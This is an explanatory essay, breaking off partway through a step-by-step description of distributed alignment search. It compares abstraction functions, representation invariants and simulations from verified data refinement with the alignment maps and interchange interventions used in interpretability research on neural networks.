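# Abstraction functions in data refinement compared with distributed alignment maps in neural networks

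## What it means for a detailed state to stand for a simpler value

Programmers use abstraction functions to prove programs correct. An abstraction function takes a detailed state of a data structure, such as the exact arrangement of a search tree in memory, and returns the simpler value that this state represents, such as a set of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute, use alignment maps. An alignment map rewrites the long list of numbers inside a network in new coordinates, so that researchers can look for a simple variable, such as whether two inputs are equal, in a small group of those coordinates. Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) introduced abstraction functions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed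 alignment search (DAS), a method that learns an alignment map from examples.

Both maps link a complicated state to a simple value, and a very small case is enough to show what such a link involves.

### Fractions as pairs of integers

Suppose a program has to do exact arithmetic with fractions in a language that offers only integers. It can store each fraction as a pair of integers, numerator first. The pairs (1,2), (2,4) and (-1,-2) then all stand for one half. Each pair is a *concrete state*, the detailed state that the system holds, and one half is the *abstract value*, the simpler thing the pair stands for. Many concrete states can share one abstract value, and some, such as (1,0), stand for no number.

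The program never touches the number one half. It only shuffles integers, following a rule that the online programming textbook at Source Academy gives for addition:

$$(n_1, d_1) + (n_2, d_2) = (n_1 d_2 + n_2 d_1,\; d_1 d_2)$$

Adding (1,3) to (1,2) gives (1·3 + 1·2, 2·3), which is (5,6). Adding (1,3) to (2,4) gives (2·3 + 1·4, 4·3), which is (10,12). The results are different pairs, but they stand for the same number. The textbook's test for equality is to cross-multiply, and 5·12 and 10·6 both equal 60.

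That agreement depends on the rule for adding pairs. If a program instead added the numerators and the denominators separately, (1,2) plus (1,3) would give (2,5), while (2,4) plus (1,3) would give (3,7). Two fifths and three sevenths are different numbers, so the answer would depend on which pair represented one half. The program therefore would not carry out any operation on the numbers themselves.

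A square diagram expresses what the correct rule achieves:

```
  one half  ----- add one third ----->  five sixths
     ^                                       ^
     | stands for                            | stands for
     |                                       |
   (2,4)    ------- add (1,3) ------->    (10,12)
```

Two routes lead from the bottom left corner of the diagram to the top right. One computes with pairs and then maps the result to the number it stands for, while the other first maps (2,4) to its number and then computes with numbers. The diagram *commutes* if both routes give the same result for every pair that stands for a number. If A is the map from pairs to numbers, the condition for addition is A(x + y) = A(x) + A(y), where the plus sign on the left is the rule for adding pairs and the one on the right is ordinary addition.

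Gannon, Hamlet and Mills (1984), in *Functional Semantics of Modules*, work through another operation on the same pairs, raising a fraction to a power by raising its numerator and denominator separately. For example, given (2,4) and the third power, the program produces (8,64), which stands for one eighth, the cube of one half. They calculate both routes round the square symbolically rather than with particular numbers, starting from an arbitrary pair with a nonzero denominator, and get the same formula from each.

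A user of the fractions package cares about whole calculations, which begin with ordinary integers, apply any number of operations on fractions, and end in something printable. Gannon and colleagues define correctness in the same terms, requiring every such sequence to give the answer that reasoning about the abstract values predicts. They call it a "strange feature" of this definition that the map from concrete to abstract does not occur in it. The map is used in the proof. If a single map makes the diagram of every operation commute and leaves ordinary data such as plain integers unchanged, then induction on the number of operations shows that every sequence gives the right answer. The map therefore lets a programmer establish that the whole package behaves correctly by checking each operation separately.

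### Abstract data types

One half is a familiar number, but programmers also need abstract values that they define themselves. They do this by specifying what can be done with the values. *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy* (Liskov, 1987) defines a data abstraction, or *abstract data type*, as a set of objects that programs can manipulate directly only through a set of operations. The paper's examples include integers and sets of integers. A program can add two integers or test them for equality, but it cannot access the binary code that the machine uses for negative numbers. Sets of integers have operations to insert a number and to test whether a number is a member.

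An *observer* is an operation that returns information about the abstract value without changing it, such as a membership test. MIT's *Abstract Data Types* (2025), a text for a programming course, defines observers as the operations that take an object of the type and return something of another type, such as a length or a truth value. Users can learn about the value only through observers, so two concrete states are the same to a user if they give the same answers to every observer, now and after any further operations.

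The programmer can therefore change the concrete state without the user noticing, as long as the abstract value stays the same. MIT's *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2022) gives a version of the fractions package that leaves results unreduced until they are printed. The printing operation then divides the numerator and denominator by their common factor, so (2,4) becomes (1,2) in memory but still represents the same fraction. An earlier version in the same text does not allow the state (2,4), because it keeps every fraction in lowest terms with a positive denominator. The two versions differ in what an observer operation may safely do. An observer that returned the stored numerator would be safe in the strict version, but in the permissive one it would return 1 for (1,2) and 2 for (2,4), even though both states represent the same abstract value.

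### Hidden states and distributed representation

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. Each position in a list is a *neuron*, and the number there is its *activation*. The vector of all activations at one layer is the *hidden state*. A language model splits text into short pieces called *tokens* and has one such vector for each token at each layer. In transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so information from an early layer can persist into later ones.

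The hidden state is a concrete state in the same sense as the pair (2,4), but much longer. It is hard to say what it stands for.

A concept more plausibly corresponds to a pattern across many neurons than to a single neuron of its own. In this account, called *distributed representation*, each neuron takes part in the patterns of several concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea in artificial networks to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Neuroscientists jokingly call the one-neuron-per-concept alternative the "grandmother cell", after an imagined brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a famous candidate, a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

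Why would a network mix its concepts like this? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate two reasons that are easy to run together. One is merely a matter of axes. Take two neurons and two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network could give each concept its own neuron. It could equally well turn this arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the first concept adds (0.71, 0.71) to the two activations and the second adds (-0.71, 0.71):

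| Concepts present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| second only | -0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 0 | 1.41 |

Both neurons now respond to both concepts, and the first neuron's value is 0 both when neither concept is present and when both are. Someone who studied each neuron separately would not find either concept clearly represented. Yet the network has lost no information, because rotating the axes back by 45 degrees separates the concepts perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that there is no reason to assume that simple variables will line up with separate groups of neurons.

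The other reason is that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as one kind of distributed representation. The smallest example in Shi and colleagues stores two concepts in a single number, as the first minus the second. A 1 means that only the first concept is present, a -1 means that only the second is, and a 0 means that either both or neither are, with no way to tell which. If each concept is independently present in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one out of ten thousand, so a reader that treats positive and negative numbers separately is nearly always right and recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. But a reader that can only scale the number and add a constant recovers only half of that variation, however rare the concepts are.

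Rotating a hidden state cannot separate two concepts whose directions overlap, because any rotation preserves the angle between them. The concepts one can find in a hidden state therefore depend partly on the kind of map one allows.

### Causal models and interventions

With fractions, we already know which abstract operation the program is meant to match. With a network, researchers first need a hypothesis about the computation, which they write as a *causal model*. A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the variables it depends on. The variables between the inputs and outputs are called *intermediate variables*. They make the model a hypothesis about how the system computes its outputs, rather than just a table of which output goes with each input.

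Geiger and colleagues use a toy model of the logical "and". It has two inputs, P and Q, each true or false. Two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, copy P and Q in that order, and the output is true only when both are true. On the input (false, true), the output is false.

To *intervene* on a variable is to force it to take a chosen value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the basic intervention as replacing the variable's own rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. If the intermediate variable V1 is set to true while the input is still (false, true), the output changes to true, because everything downstream follows from V1's new value. This shows that the output depends on V1, whereas observation alone could show only that the two vary together.

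A network allows the same treatment, since it too is a causal model, with neurons for variables. Geiger and colleagues pair their toy model with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "and" without error. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its rules come to

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and the answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ - 1.8 is above zero. The input (0,1) gives h₁ = -0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, hence an output of -1.2, which means false. Now force h₁ to 1.34. The output rises to 0.48, and the answer becomes true.

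This shows that the output depends on the first neuron. It looks like the intervention on V1, but it does not establish that the neuron stands for V1. The formula shows that the neuron mixes both inputs. Also, 1.34 is above the neuron's highest value on the four possible inputs, 0.94, so the experiment put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself.

### Two claims of the same form

*Causal abstraction* is the name for the relation that would justify such a conclusion. In the vocabulary of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the network is the low-level causal model, with the dimensions of its hidden vectors as variables, and the hypothesis is the high-level one. Geiger and colleagues state the ideal condition as an equation. Let L be the network, H the simple model, and τ a map that translates the network's states, inputs and interventions into those of the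 simple model. Then for every input x and every intervention that sets some neurons I to values i,

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The left side gives the result of running the network with the intervention in place and then translating the outcome, while the right side gives the result of translating first and then running the simple model. This is again a commuting diagram, but it must also commute after someone overwrites part of the state.

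Researchers in both fields claim that a complicated state stands for a simple value, and they use the same kind of diagram to make the claim precise. This section describes exactly what is claimed in each field and what would make it true.

What a pair of numbers stands for depends on the convention used to interpret it. Gannon and colleagues mention that a package for complex numbers might store either a real and an imaginary part or a magnitude and an angle. The pair (0,1) stands for the imaginary unit i under the first convention and for zero under the second. The package's designer chooses the convention, and the operations follow it. MIT teaches its students that the designer has to decide which concrete states are legal and how to interpret them, and should write both decisions down next to the code.

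Nobody decided what the internal states of a trained network stand for. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a network learns, not what it learns. The toy network's inputs and outputs are still easy to interpret, because its makers feed in 1 for true and read a positive output as true. No such convention exists for the intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers have to discover the maps for these variables and verify them by experiment, so the evidence for a map has to come from the same network that the map is supposed to explain.

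## Abstraction functions and representation invariants for data structures

The designer of a data structure decides what its states represent, and the operations must respect that decision. In a 1972 paper, Hoare gave programmers a way to prove that they do. He described the paper as "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work, but *On Proving the Correctness of Data Type Implementations* (Subrahmanyam, 1979) listed his method among the most widely used techniques for such proofs.

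*Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) restates the method's two parts, a *representation invariant* and an abstraction function. The invariant is a condition on concrete states that must hold when a program creates the data structure and after every operation. The abstraction function needs to give an abstract value only for states that satisfy this condition. Here c is a concrete state, I(c) means that c satisfies the invariant, and A(c) is the abstract value of c.

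### Which states are legitimate

MIT's *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2024) uses a set of characters stored as a string as its running example. The abstraction function A maps each string to the set of characters it contains, so A("acb") = {a, b, c}. The function is many-to-one, because "abc" maps to the same set. It is also *onto*, meaning that at least one string represents each set of characters.

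The designer may also require that strings representing sets never repeat a character. The abstraction function is then *partial* because it is undefined for strings such as "abbc", which no longer represent any set.

If no legitimate string has repeated characters, a program can remove a character by deleting its first occurrence, without searching the rest of the string. Without this restriction, the same code could fail. Removing b from "abbc" would leave "abc", which still contains b.

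The other operations must also keep the string free of repeats. Suppose a second programmer writes the operation that adds a character and appends it to the string without checking whether it is already there. Adding the character a to "a" gives "aa", and removing a then gives "a", so a is still in the set after the user has removed it. The appending code would be correct if the invariant allowed every string, but the removing code relies on an invariant that forbids repeats. Each programmer can use the invariant to see what the other operations guarantee and what they rely on.

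Authors differ on whether the abstraction function A should be defined for states that violate the invariant I. MIT defines A only where I holds, so it tells students to state I purely in terms of the concrete state, because a state that violates I has no abstract value to refer to. Other authors let A return some value for every state and require correct behaviour only where I holds. The choice makes no difference to proofs about the operations.

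### What the programmer has to prove

Let c₀ be the concrete state that a newly created data structure has, and a₀ the abstract value that it is supposed to have. For each operation that changes the value, let op_C be the code that runs on concrete states and op_A the intended operation on abstract values, with x for any further argument, such as the number to insert. For each observer, let obs_C be the code and obs_A the intended answer. The programmer then has to prove four things:

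$$I(c_0) \;\text{ and }\; A(c_0) = a_0$$

$$I(c) \Rightarrow I\big(\mathrm{op}_C(c,x)\big)$$

$$I(c) \Rightarrow A\big(\mathrm{op}_C(c,x)\big) = \mathrm{op}_A\big(A(c),x\big)$$

$$I(c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{obs}_C(c,x) = \mathrm{obs}_A\big(A(c),x\big)$$

The initial state must be legitimate and stand for the right value. Every operation must take legitimate states to legitimate states. The equation for op_C is the commuting diagram from the fractions example, restricted to legitimate states. A appears only on the right of the equation for observers because an observer returns an ordinary value, such as true or false, that needs no translation.

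In real programs, some operations make sense only for some values. *Abstraction and Verification in Alphard* (Wulf, London and Shaw, 1976) works through the example of a stack with a maximum size. A stack is a sequence that users change only at one end, by *pushing* a new element or *popping* the last one. The concrete state is an array of n cells with a counter k, and it represents the sequence in the first k cells. The invariant is 0 ≤ k ≤ n.

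Take n = 3, with 5, 7 and 9 in the cells and k = 2. This state stands for the sequence 5, 7. Popping only lowers the counter to 1, so the state now stands for the sequence 5, although the 7 is still in the array. Pushing 8 then overwrites the 7 and raises the counter to 2, which gives the sequence 5, 8. On a full stack, however, pushing would raise the counter to 4 and break the invariant. The specification therefore gives the push operation a *precondition*, that the stack holds fewer than n elements, and a *postcondition*, that the new sequence is the old one with x at the end. Wulf and colleagues report Hoare's obligation for each operation in this form:

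$$I(c) \wedge \mathrm{pre}(A(c)) \;\;\{\,\mathrm{op}_C\,\}\;\; I(c) \wedge \mathrm{post}(A(c))$$

The formula means that if the condition on the left holds before the code in braces runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards. It combines the second and third obligations above and limits them to legal uses of the operation. Wulf and colleagues split it again in a different way, into one part that concerns only what the code does to arrays and counters and another that is pure logic and connects those facts to sequences. They hoped the automatic provers of the time could handle these smaller pieces, and they show how to derive either version from the other. They also add a check, which Hoare did not make explicit, that every legitimate concrete state represents a legitimate abstract value. This is easy for the stack because a counter between 0 and n always gives a sequence of at most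 n elements.

### Why these proofs cover every reachable state

Programmers call a program that uses a data type a *client*. Induction on the number of operations covers every calculation with fractions. It also works when only some concrete states are legitimate, but then each step of the induction must also show that the invariant holds.

Suppose a client starts from c₀ and applies a sequence of operations, producing the concrete states c₁, c₂ and so on. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the values the same operations would produce if they acted directly on abstract values. The claim is that I(cₙ) holds and A(cₙ) = aₙ after any number n of operations.

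For n = 0 this is the obligation about the initial state. Now assume that the claim holds for n, and let the client apply one more operation. The new state is legitimate because the operation preserves I. Its abstract value is

$$A(c_{n+1}) = A\big(\mathrm{op}_C(c_n,x)\big) = \mathrm{op}_A\big(A(c_n),x\big) = \mathrm{op}_A(a_n,x) = a_{n+1}$$

where the second step uses the commuting diagram, which applies because cₙ is legitimate, and the third uses the assumption that A(cₙ) = aₙ. An observer applied at any point then returns obs_A(aₙ, x), which is the right answer.

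According to Wulf and colleagues, Hoare proved the result with this kind of induction, assuming that both the abstract and the concrete program terminate. In *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages*, Tennent recalls that Hoare considered it "a fairly obvious theorem", but adds that for a long time nobody could prove it rigorously for realistic languages. The obstacle was the lack of a satisfactory mathematical account of local variables in languages where procedures can take other procedures as arguments.

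The induction also shows which abstract values a data structure has to represent. MIT and VDM, a software development method that adopted Hoare's technique, both require the abstraction function to be onto. Wulf and colleagues see no need to prove this separately, because any abstract value that a client can reach by applying operations is represented by the concrete state that the same operations produce. Values that no client can reach do not need to be represented.

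Subrahmanyam objects instead that the programmer should not have to supply an abstraction function. Like Gannon and colleagues, Subrahmanyam defines correctness by the answers a client receives, and then proves that every correct implementation has an abstraction function, provided that values count as equal when no observer can tell them apart. Concrete states count as equal under the same condition. If a client pushes 8 onto the stack and pops it, the array may differ from the original because the 8 stays in an unused cell, but no sequence of pushes, pops and observations will reveal the difference.

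Writing an abstraction function down still saves the prover the trouble of finding an argument from observers alone.

#### Only the type's own operations may touch the state

The induction assumes that each state comes from the previous one through one of the type's operations. If other code can write to the concrete state between operations, the next operation may start from an illegitimate state, and the obligations then don't guarantee anything about its result. Wulf and colleagues therefore require that no other part of the program manipulate the representation directly.

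Many languages let a designer mark parts of the state as private, so that client code cannot name them. MIT's example of a tweet shows why this may not be enough. The tweet stores its author, text and time in private fields, and it is not supposed to change after its creation. The time is an object that code can modify, and an observer returns the stored object instead of a copy. Suppose client code is meant to repeat the tweet an hour later. It gets the time from the observer, adds an hour to it and uses it to create a second tweet, which unintentionally changes the time of the first tweet as well.

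MIT calls this *representation exposure*. Java 1.1 had a security bug of this kind. A method that listed who had signed a piece of code returned the internal array itself, so a caller could overwrite its entries. The usual remedy is to return a copy.

MIT's rule for invariants therefore requires that the representation not be exposed, in addition to its conditions on the operations. The rule covers observers because they can also change the concrete state, as when the fractions package reduces a fraction to print it. Such an observer must return the right answer, preserve the invariant, and leave the abstract value A(c) unchanged.

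### Search trees that store sets

A *binary tree* is either empty or a node that holds an element x, a left subtree l and a right subtree r. Nipkow (2024), in *Functional Data Structures with Isabelle/HOL*, uses such trees to store sets and defines the abstraction function by two equations:

$$\mathrm{set\_tree}(\text{empty}) = \{\}$$

$$\mathrm{set\_tree}(l,x,r) = \mathrm{set\_tree}(l) \cup \{x\} \cup \mathrm{set\_tree}(r)$$

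For the tree with 2 at the root and 1 and 3 below it, the second equation gives {1} ∪ {2} ∪ {3}, which is {1, 2, 3}. The function is defined for every binary tree, whatever the order of its elements.

A *search tree* satisfies an additional condition, the *order invariant*. At every node, all elements in the left subtree are smaller than the element at the node, and all elements in the right subtree are larger. This makes lookup fast, because a program can compare the target number with the root and then search only the left subtree if the number is smaller, or only the right subtree if it is larger. It repeats this at each subtree, returning "present" if it finds the number and "absent" if it reaches an empty subtree.

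Many search trees can represent the same set. For {1, 2, 3, 4}, choosing the root determines which elements go on each side, so one can count the trees root by root. A two-element set has two search trees, and a three-element set has five.

| Root | Left side | Right side | Search trees | AVL-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
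| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | nothing | 5 | 0 |

In total, 14 concrete states represent this one abstract value. The last column counts the AVL trees, named after their inventors, Adelson-Velsky and Landis. The *height* of a tree is the number of nodes on its longest downward path, and in an AVL tree the heights of the left and right subtrees differ by at most one at every node. Only 4 of the 14 trees meet this condition. For example, no tree with 1 at the root meets it, because the left subtree has height 0 and the right subtree has height at least 2.

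#### An insertion and a tree rotation

Take the tree with 1 at the root and 2 as its right child, and insert 3. Insertion follows the same path as lookup. Since 3 is larger than 1 and then larger than 2, it ends up to the right of 2:

```
   1                1                  2
    \                \                / \
     2    ----->      2    ----->    1   3
                       \
         insert 3       3   rotate
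```

After the insertion, the root's left subtree has height 0 and its right subtree has height 2, which violates the AVL condition. The program repairs this with a *tree rotation*, which makes 2 the root and moves 1 below it.

| State | Value of set_tree | In order | AVL-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| before insertion | {1, 2} | yes | yes |
| after adding the node | {1, 2, 3} | yes | no |
| after the tree rotation | {1, 2, 3} | yes | yes |

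The commuting diagram holds for the whole operation because the final tree represents {1, 2, 3}, which equals {1, 2} ∪ {3}. The tree rotation alone changes the concrete state but not the abstract value. Every such rotation turns a node x with left subtree t₁ and right child y, whose subtrees are t₂ and t₃, into a node y with right subtree t₃ and left child x, whose subtrees are t₁ and t₂. The elements stay the same, so set_tree returns the same set.

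The middle tree violates the balance condition, but only during the insertion. An invariant has to hold when an operation starts and when it finishes. In between, the code may break it, as long as no client can see or use the intermediate state.

#### A tree out of order

The abstraction function set_tree maps a tree with 2 at the root and 3 as its left child to the set {2, 3}. But a lookup for 3 goes right from the root because 3 is larger than 2, reaches an empty subtree and reports that 3 is absent. Since 3 is in the set, the obligation for observers fails in this state.

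Deletion also fails. An attempt to delete 3 searches the same wrong subtree, finds nothing and leaves the tree unchanged, so the result still represents {2, 3} instead of {2}. Insertion, however, still gives the right set. Inserting 3 places a second copy to the right of 2, and the new tree, with 3 on both sides, again represents {2, 3}. The equation for insertion holds for every binary tree, because insertion either finds the element or adds it, and set_tree gives the same set wherever the element is added.

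A programmer who checked only that insertion commutes with set_tree would therefore miss the problem. Insertion must preserve the order invariant because lookup and deletion rely on it.

### Order for correct answers, balance for speed

Leaving the tree unbalanced after inserting 3 is less serious. Lookup still finds 1, 2 and 3 and rejects every other number, but finding 3 takes three comparisons instead of the two needed in the balanced tree.

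The difference becomes serious with larger sets. If a client inserts the numbers from one to a million in ascending order and the program never rebalances the tree, each number becomes the right child of the one before. The tree becomes a chain of height 1,000,000, and looking up the last number takes a million comparisons. The minimum height for a binary tree with a million elements is 20, because a tree of height h holds at most 2ʰ - 1 elements.

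*Red-black trees* come close to this minimum. Every node is red or black, no red node has a red child, and all paths from the root to an empty subtree contain the same number of black nodes. The longest possible path alternates red and black nodes, so it is at most about twice as long as the shortest. Nipkow's lecture slides give the resulting bound on the height of a red-black tree with n elements as 2 log₂(n + 1), so a tree with a million elements has height at most 39.

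The function set_tree collects elements and ignores colours, so two trees that differ only in colour represent the same abstract set. The *balance invariant*, the general name for conditions such as the AVL or red-black rules, matters to the client only for speed. Observers return the same answers whether or not it holds.

A representation invariant can combine conditions that serve different purposes. Hoare's obligations require the programmer to show that each operation preserves every condition the operations' correctness relies on. If the programmer also includes balance in I, the proof provides a guarantee about speed, but the proof of correct answers may never use the balance condition.

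### Machine-checked proofs for eight kinds of tree

Nipkow's *Automatic Functional Correctness Proofs for Functional Search Trees* (2016) carries out Hoare's programme for eight kinds of search tree. The proofs run in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof and can find some of the steps itself. They show that insertion, deletion and lookup agree with the corresponding operations on sets, and that insertion and deletion keep the tree in order. The table describes each tree and gives the number of functions in its insertion and deletion code and the number of lemmas about those functions that the proofs needed.

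| Kind of tree | What keeps it shallow | Functions | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | nothing | 3 | 3 |
| AVL | heights of sibling subtrees differ by at most one | 8 | 6 |
| Red-black | rules about node colours | 11 | 11 |
| 2-3 | nodes have two or three children, and all paths have equal length | 12 | 10 |
| 2-3-4 | the same, with up to four children | 16 | 14 |
| 1-2 brother | equal path lengths, with some one-child nodes as padding | 10 | 10 |
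| AA | a binary encoding of 2-3 trees | 8 | 6 |
| Splay | every access moves an element to the root | 4 | 5 |

In a splay tree, even an observer such as lookup changes the concrete state, rearranging the tree so that frequently accessed elements stay near the top.

#### Why the proofs go through sorted lists

A direct proof would use set_tree as the abstraction function. Nipkow instead takes two steps, from trees to lists and from lists to sets. The first step is the *inorder traversal*, which lists the left subtree, then the element at the root, then the right subtree. With @ for joining two lists,

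$$\mathrm{inorder}(l,x,r) = \mathrm{inorder}(l) \;@\; [x] \;@\; \mathrm{inorder}(r)$$

The second step collects the elements of a list into a set, and the two steps together give the same result as set_tree.

Lists suit an automatic prover better than sets do. The order invariant for trees contains statements about *all* elements of a subtree, which complicate automatic proofs. With lists, the invariant is just that the inorder list is sorted and has no repeats. The same set can also be written in different ways, such as {1, 2} or {2, 1}, while two lists are equal only if they have the same items in the same order.

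The list representation makes it almost trivial for a machine to check that rebalancing preserves a tree's elements and their order. In the example, the inorder list is [1, 2, 3] both before and after the rotation. In the general case, both trees give the elements of t₁, then x, then those of t₂, then y, then those of t₃. Nipkow observes that people find it obvious that such a step preserves the elements and their order, because they see the same sequence on both sides.

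For insertion, the new commuting diagram is

$$\mathrm{inorder}(\mathrm{insert}(x,t)) = \mathrm{ins\_list}(x, \mathrm{inorder}(t))$$

where ins_list walks along a list from the left and puts x before the first larger element, unless it meets x itself on the way. The proof is by induction on the tree. Suppose the root holds a, and x is larger than a. The tree code then inserts x into the right subtree r without looking at the left subtree l:

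$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{inorder}(\mathrm{insert}(x,t)) &= \mathrm{inorder}(l) \;@\; [a] \;@\; \mathrm{inorder}(\mathrm{insert}(x,r)) \\ &= \mathrm{inorder}(l) \;@\; [a] \;@\; \mathrm{ins\_list}(x, \mathrm{inorder}(r)) \\ &= \mathrm{ins\_list}(x,\; \mathrm{inorder}(l) \;@\; [a] \;@\; \mathrm{inorder}(r))\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the code, and the second uses the induction hypothesis for the smaller tree r. The third needs the order invariant. Since ins_list starts from the left, it reaches r only if every element of l is smaller than x. The invariant guarantees this because those elements are smaller than a. Without the invariant, the equation can fail. If the root is 1 and its left child is 5, inserting 3 gives a tree with the list [5, 1, 3], but ins_list turns [5, 1] into [3, 5, 1]. Both lists have the same set of elements, {1, 3, 5}, which is why insertion could satisfy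 the equation for set_tree even in a tree that is out of order.

Steps such as the third line follow from a small library of lemmas about sorted lists. Nipkow proved these lemmas once and used them for all eight kinds of tree, although splay trees needed six more lemmas.

#### What still needed a person

Nipkow calls a proof "automatic" if it needed only an instruction to use induction and a single call to Isabelle's general-purpose prover. A person still had to think of the lemmas about auxiliary functions. Most follow a simple pattern, for example that a rebalancing function leaves the inorder list unchanged.

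One of the harder lemmas to invent concerns deletion. To delete an element with two subtrees, the code replaces it with the smallest element of the right subtree. A helper function removes that smallest element from the right subtree and returns it with the remaining tree. The lemma is that putting the element in front of the remaining tree's list gives the list of the original right subtree.

The proofs that operations preserve balance were also manual, and they differ between kinds of tree. Nipkow's later lecture slides mention 14 simple lemmas before the main theorem for insertion into red-black trees.

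The proofs that AVL and red-black trees return correct answers do not assume balance. A mistake in the rebalancing conditions could make such a tree slow, but lookups would still be correct as long as every step preserved the inorder list. Correctness and balance are harder to separate in 2-3 trees. When deletion makes one subtree shallower, the code repairs the tree with material from its sibling, and it has no case for an empty sibling. The sibling cannot be empty in a balanced tree, because the subtree that lost height had at least one node before, and its sibling was equally high. In an unbalanced tree the sibling could be empty, and the result would then be undefined. The proof for deletion must therefore assume balance as well as order.

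Nipkow's verification of AA trees uncovered three bugs in a published program that came without proofs. The attempt to verify deletion failed because one function continued down the wrong branch of the tree. Proving the balance invariant then exposed a missing call to the function that restores balance and an error in a helper that computes a node's level.

Two reviewers suspected that proofs through lists would suit *tries* less well. A trie is a tree in which the path to a node encodes the element, so the node's position replaces comparisons. Nipkow tried the approach on a binary trie and agreed, because a direct proof was easy while the proof through lists was longer and less automatic.

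### Operations with several permitted results

All these proofs assume that an operation has exactly one right result, but a specification may allow several. Wulf and colleagues mention an operation that returns an arbitrary element of a set. Two arrays with the same elements in different orders represent the same set, yet code that returns the first entry gives two different correct answers. In other cases no abstraction function exists. Suppose a specification describes an object that tosses a coin when it is created and reports the result on request, while the code waits for the first request, then tosses the coin and remembers the result. No client can tell the difference, but before the first request the concrete state represents neither heads nor tails. To handle such cases, He and colleagues replace the abstraction function and the invariant with a single relation, a *simulation*,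 which can link one concrete state to several abstract values. They also treat operations as relations, since each may lead from one state to several. An *upwards simulation* S goes from concrete states to abstract values, and for every concrete operation C and its abstract counterpart A it must satisfy C;S ⊆ S;A, where the semicolon means "followed by". Any value reachable by running the concrete operation and then applying S must also be reachable by applying S first and then running the abstract operation. This is the commuting diagram with inclusion in place of equality, because a program may produce fewer results than its specification permits. For the coin, S links the undecided state to both heads and tails. A *downwards simulation* R goes from abstract to concrete and must satisfy R;C ⊆ A;R. With matching conditions on how programs start and finish, either kind of simulation is enough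 to prove a data type correct. Neither kind alone covers every correct data type, but He and colleagues prove that the two together do.

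## How distributed alignment search maps activations to variables

Nobody has written an abstraction function for a trained network, so researchers who use distributed alignment search (DAS) start from a hypothesised abstract algorithm. They work out how the algorithm's answer would change if one of its variables took a different value. Then they search for a part of the network's hidden state whose replacement changes the network's answer in the same way.

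### Interchange interventions

The basic experiment is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records part of the hidden state. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, overwrites the same part with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers finish. The replacement values are always ones the network computes for a real input. The earlier experiment that forced the toy network's first neuron to 1.34 did not guarantee this.

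The same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output. For example, in the toy algorithm for "and", the base input could be (false, true) and the source input (true, true). V1, the copy of the first input, is true in the source run, and putting that value into the base run changes the algorithm's answer from false to true.

If the network's first neuron stands for V1, then copying its value from the source run should also change the network's answer to true. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 in the network's rules are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees:

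$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The source (1,1) gives h₁ = 0.60, and the base (0,1) gives h₂ = 0.94. The output is then h₁ + h₂ - 1.8 = -0.26, which is below zero, so the answer stays false. One such mismatch refutes the claim that the first neuron stands for V1 and the second for V2.

The swap fails because it copies only the change in h₁. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises h₁ by 0.94 and h₂ by 0.34, and together these increases would raise the base's output from -1.20 to 0.08.

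The rules for h₁ and h₂ rotate the input by 20 degrees, so one can undo the rotation before making the swap:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ$$

Substituting the rules for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so each new coordinate depends on only one input. The table shows both versions of the experiment for the same base and source.

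| | Swapping the first neuron | Swapping the first rotated coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| base (0,1) | h = (-0.34, 0.94) | y = (0, 1) |
| source (1,1) | h = (0.60, 1.28) | y = (1, 1) |
| base after the swap | h = (0.60, 0.94) | y = (1, 1) |
| the result as neuron activations | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| output | -0.26 | 0.08 |
| answer | false | true |

After the rotation, the swap produces the same answer as the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative conclusion "spurious" because it depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

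### Learning the rotation

In the toy network one can read the right angle off the weights. In a real network the hidden state may have thousands of dimensions and nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it from examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a high-level algorithm, a variable in it, a layer of the network (and, in a language model, a token position), and the number of coordinates to reserve for the variable.
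2. Pick a base and a source input, and run the algorithm on the base with the variable's value from the source. This gives the answer that the network should produce.
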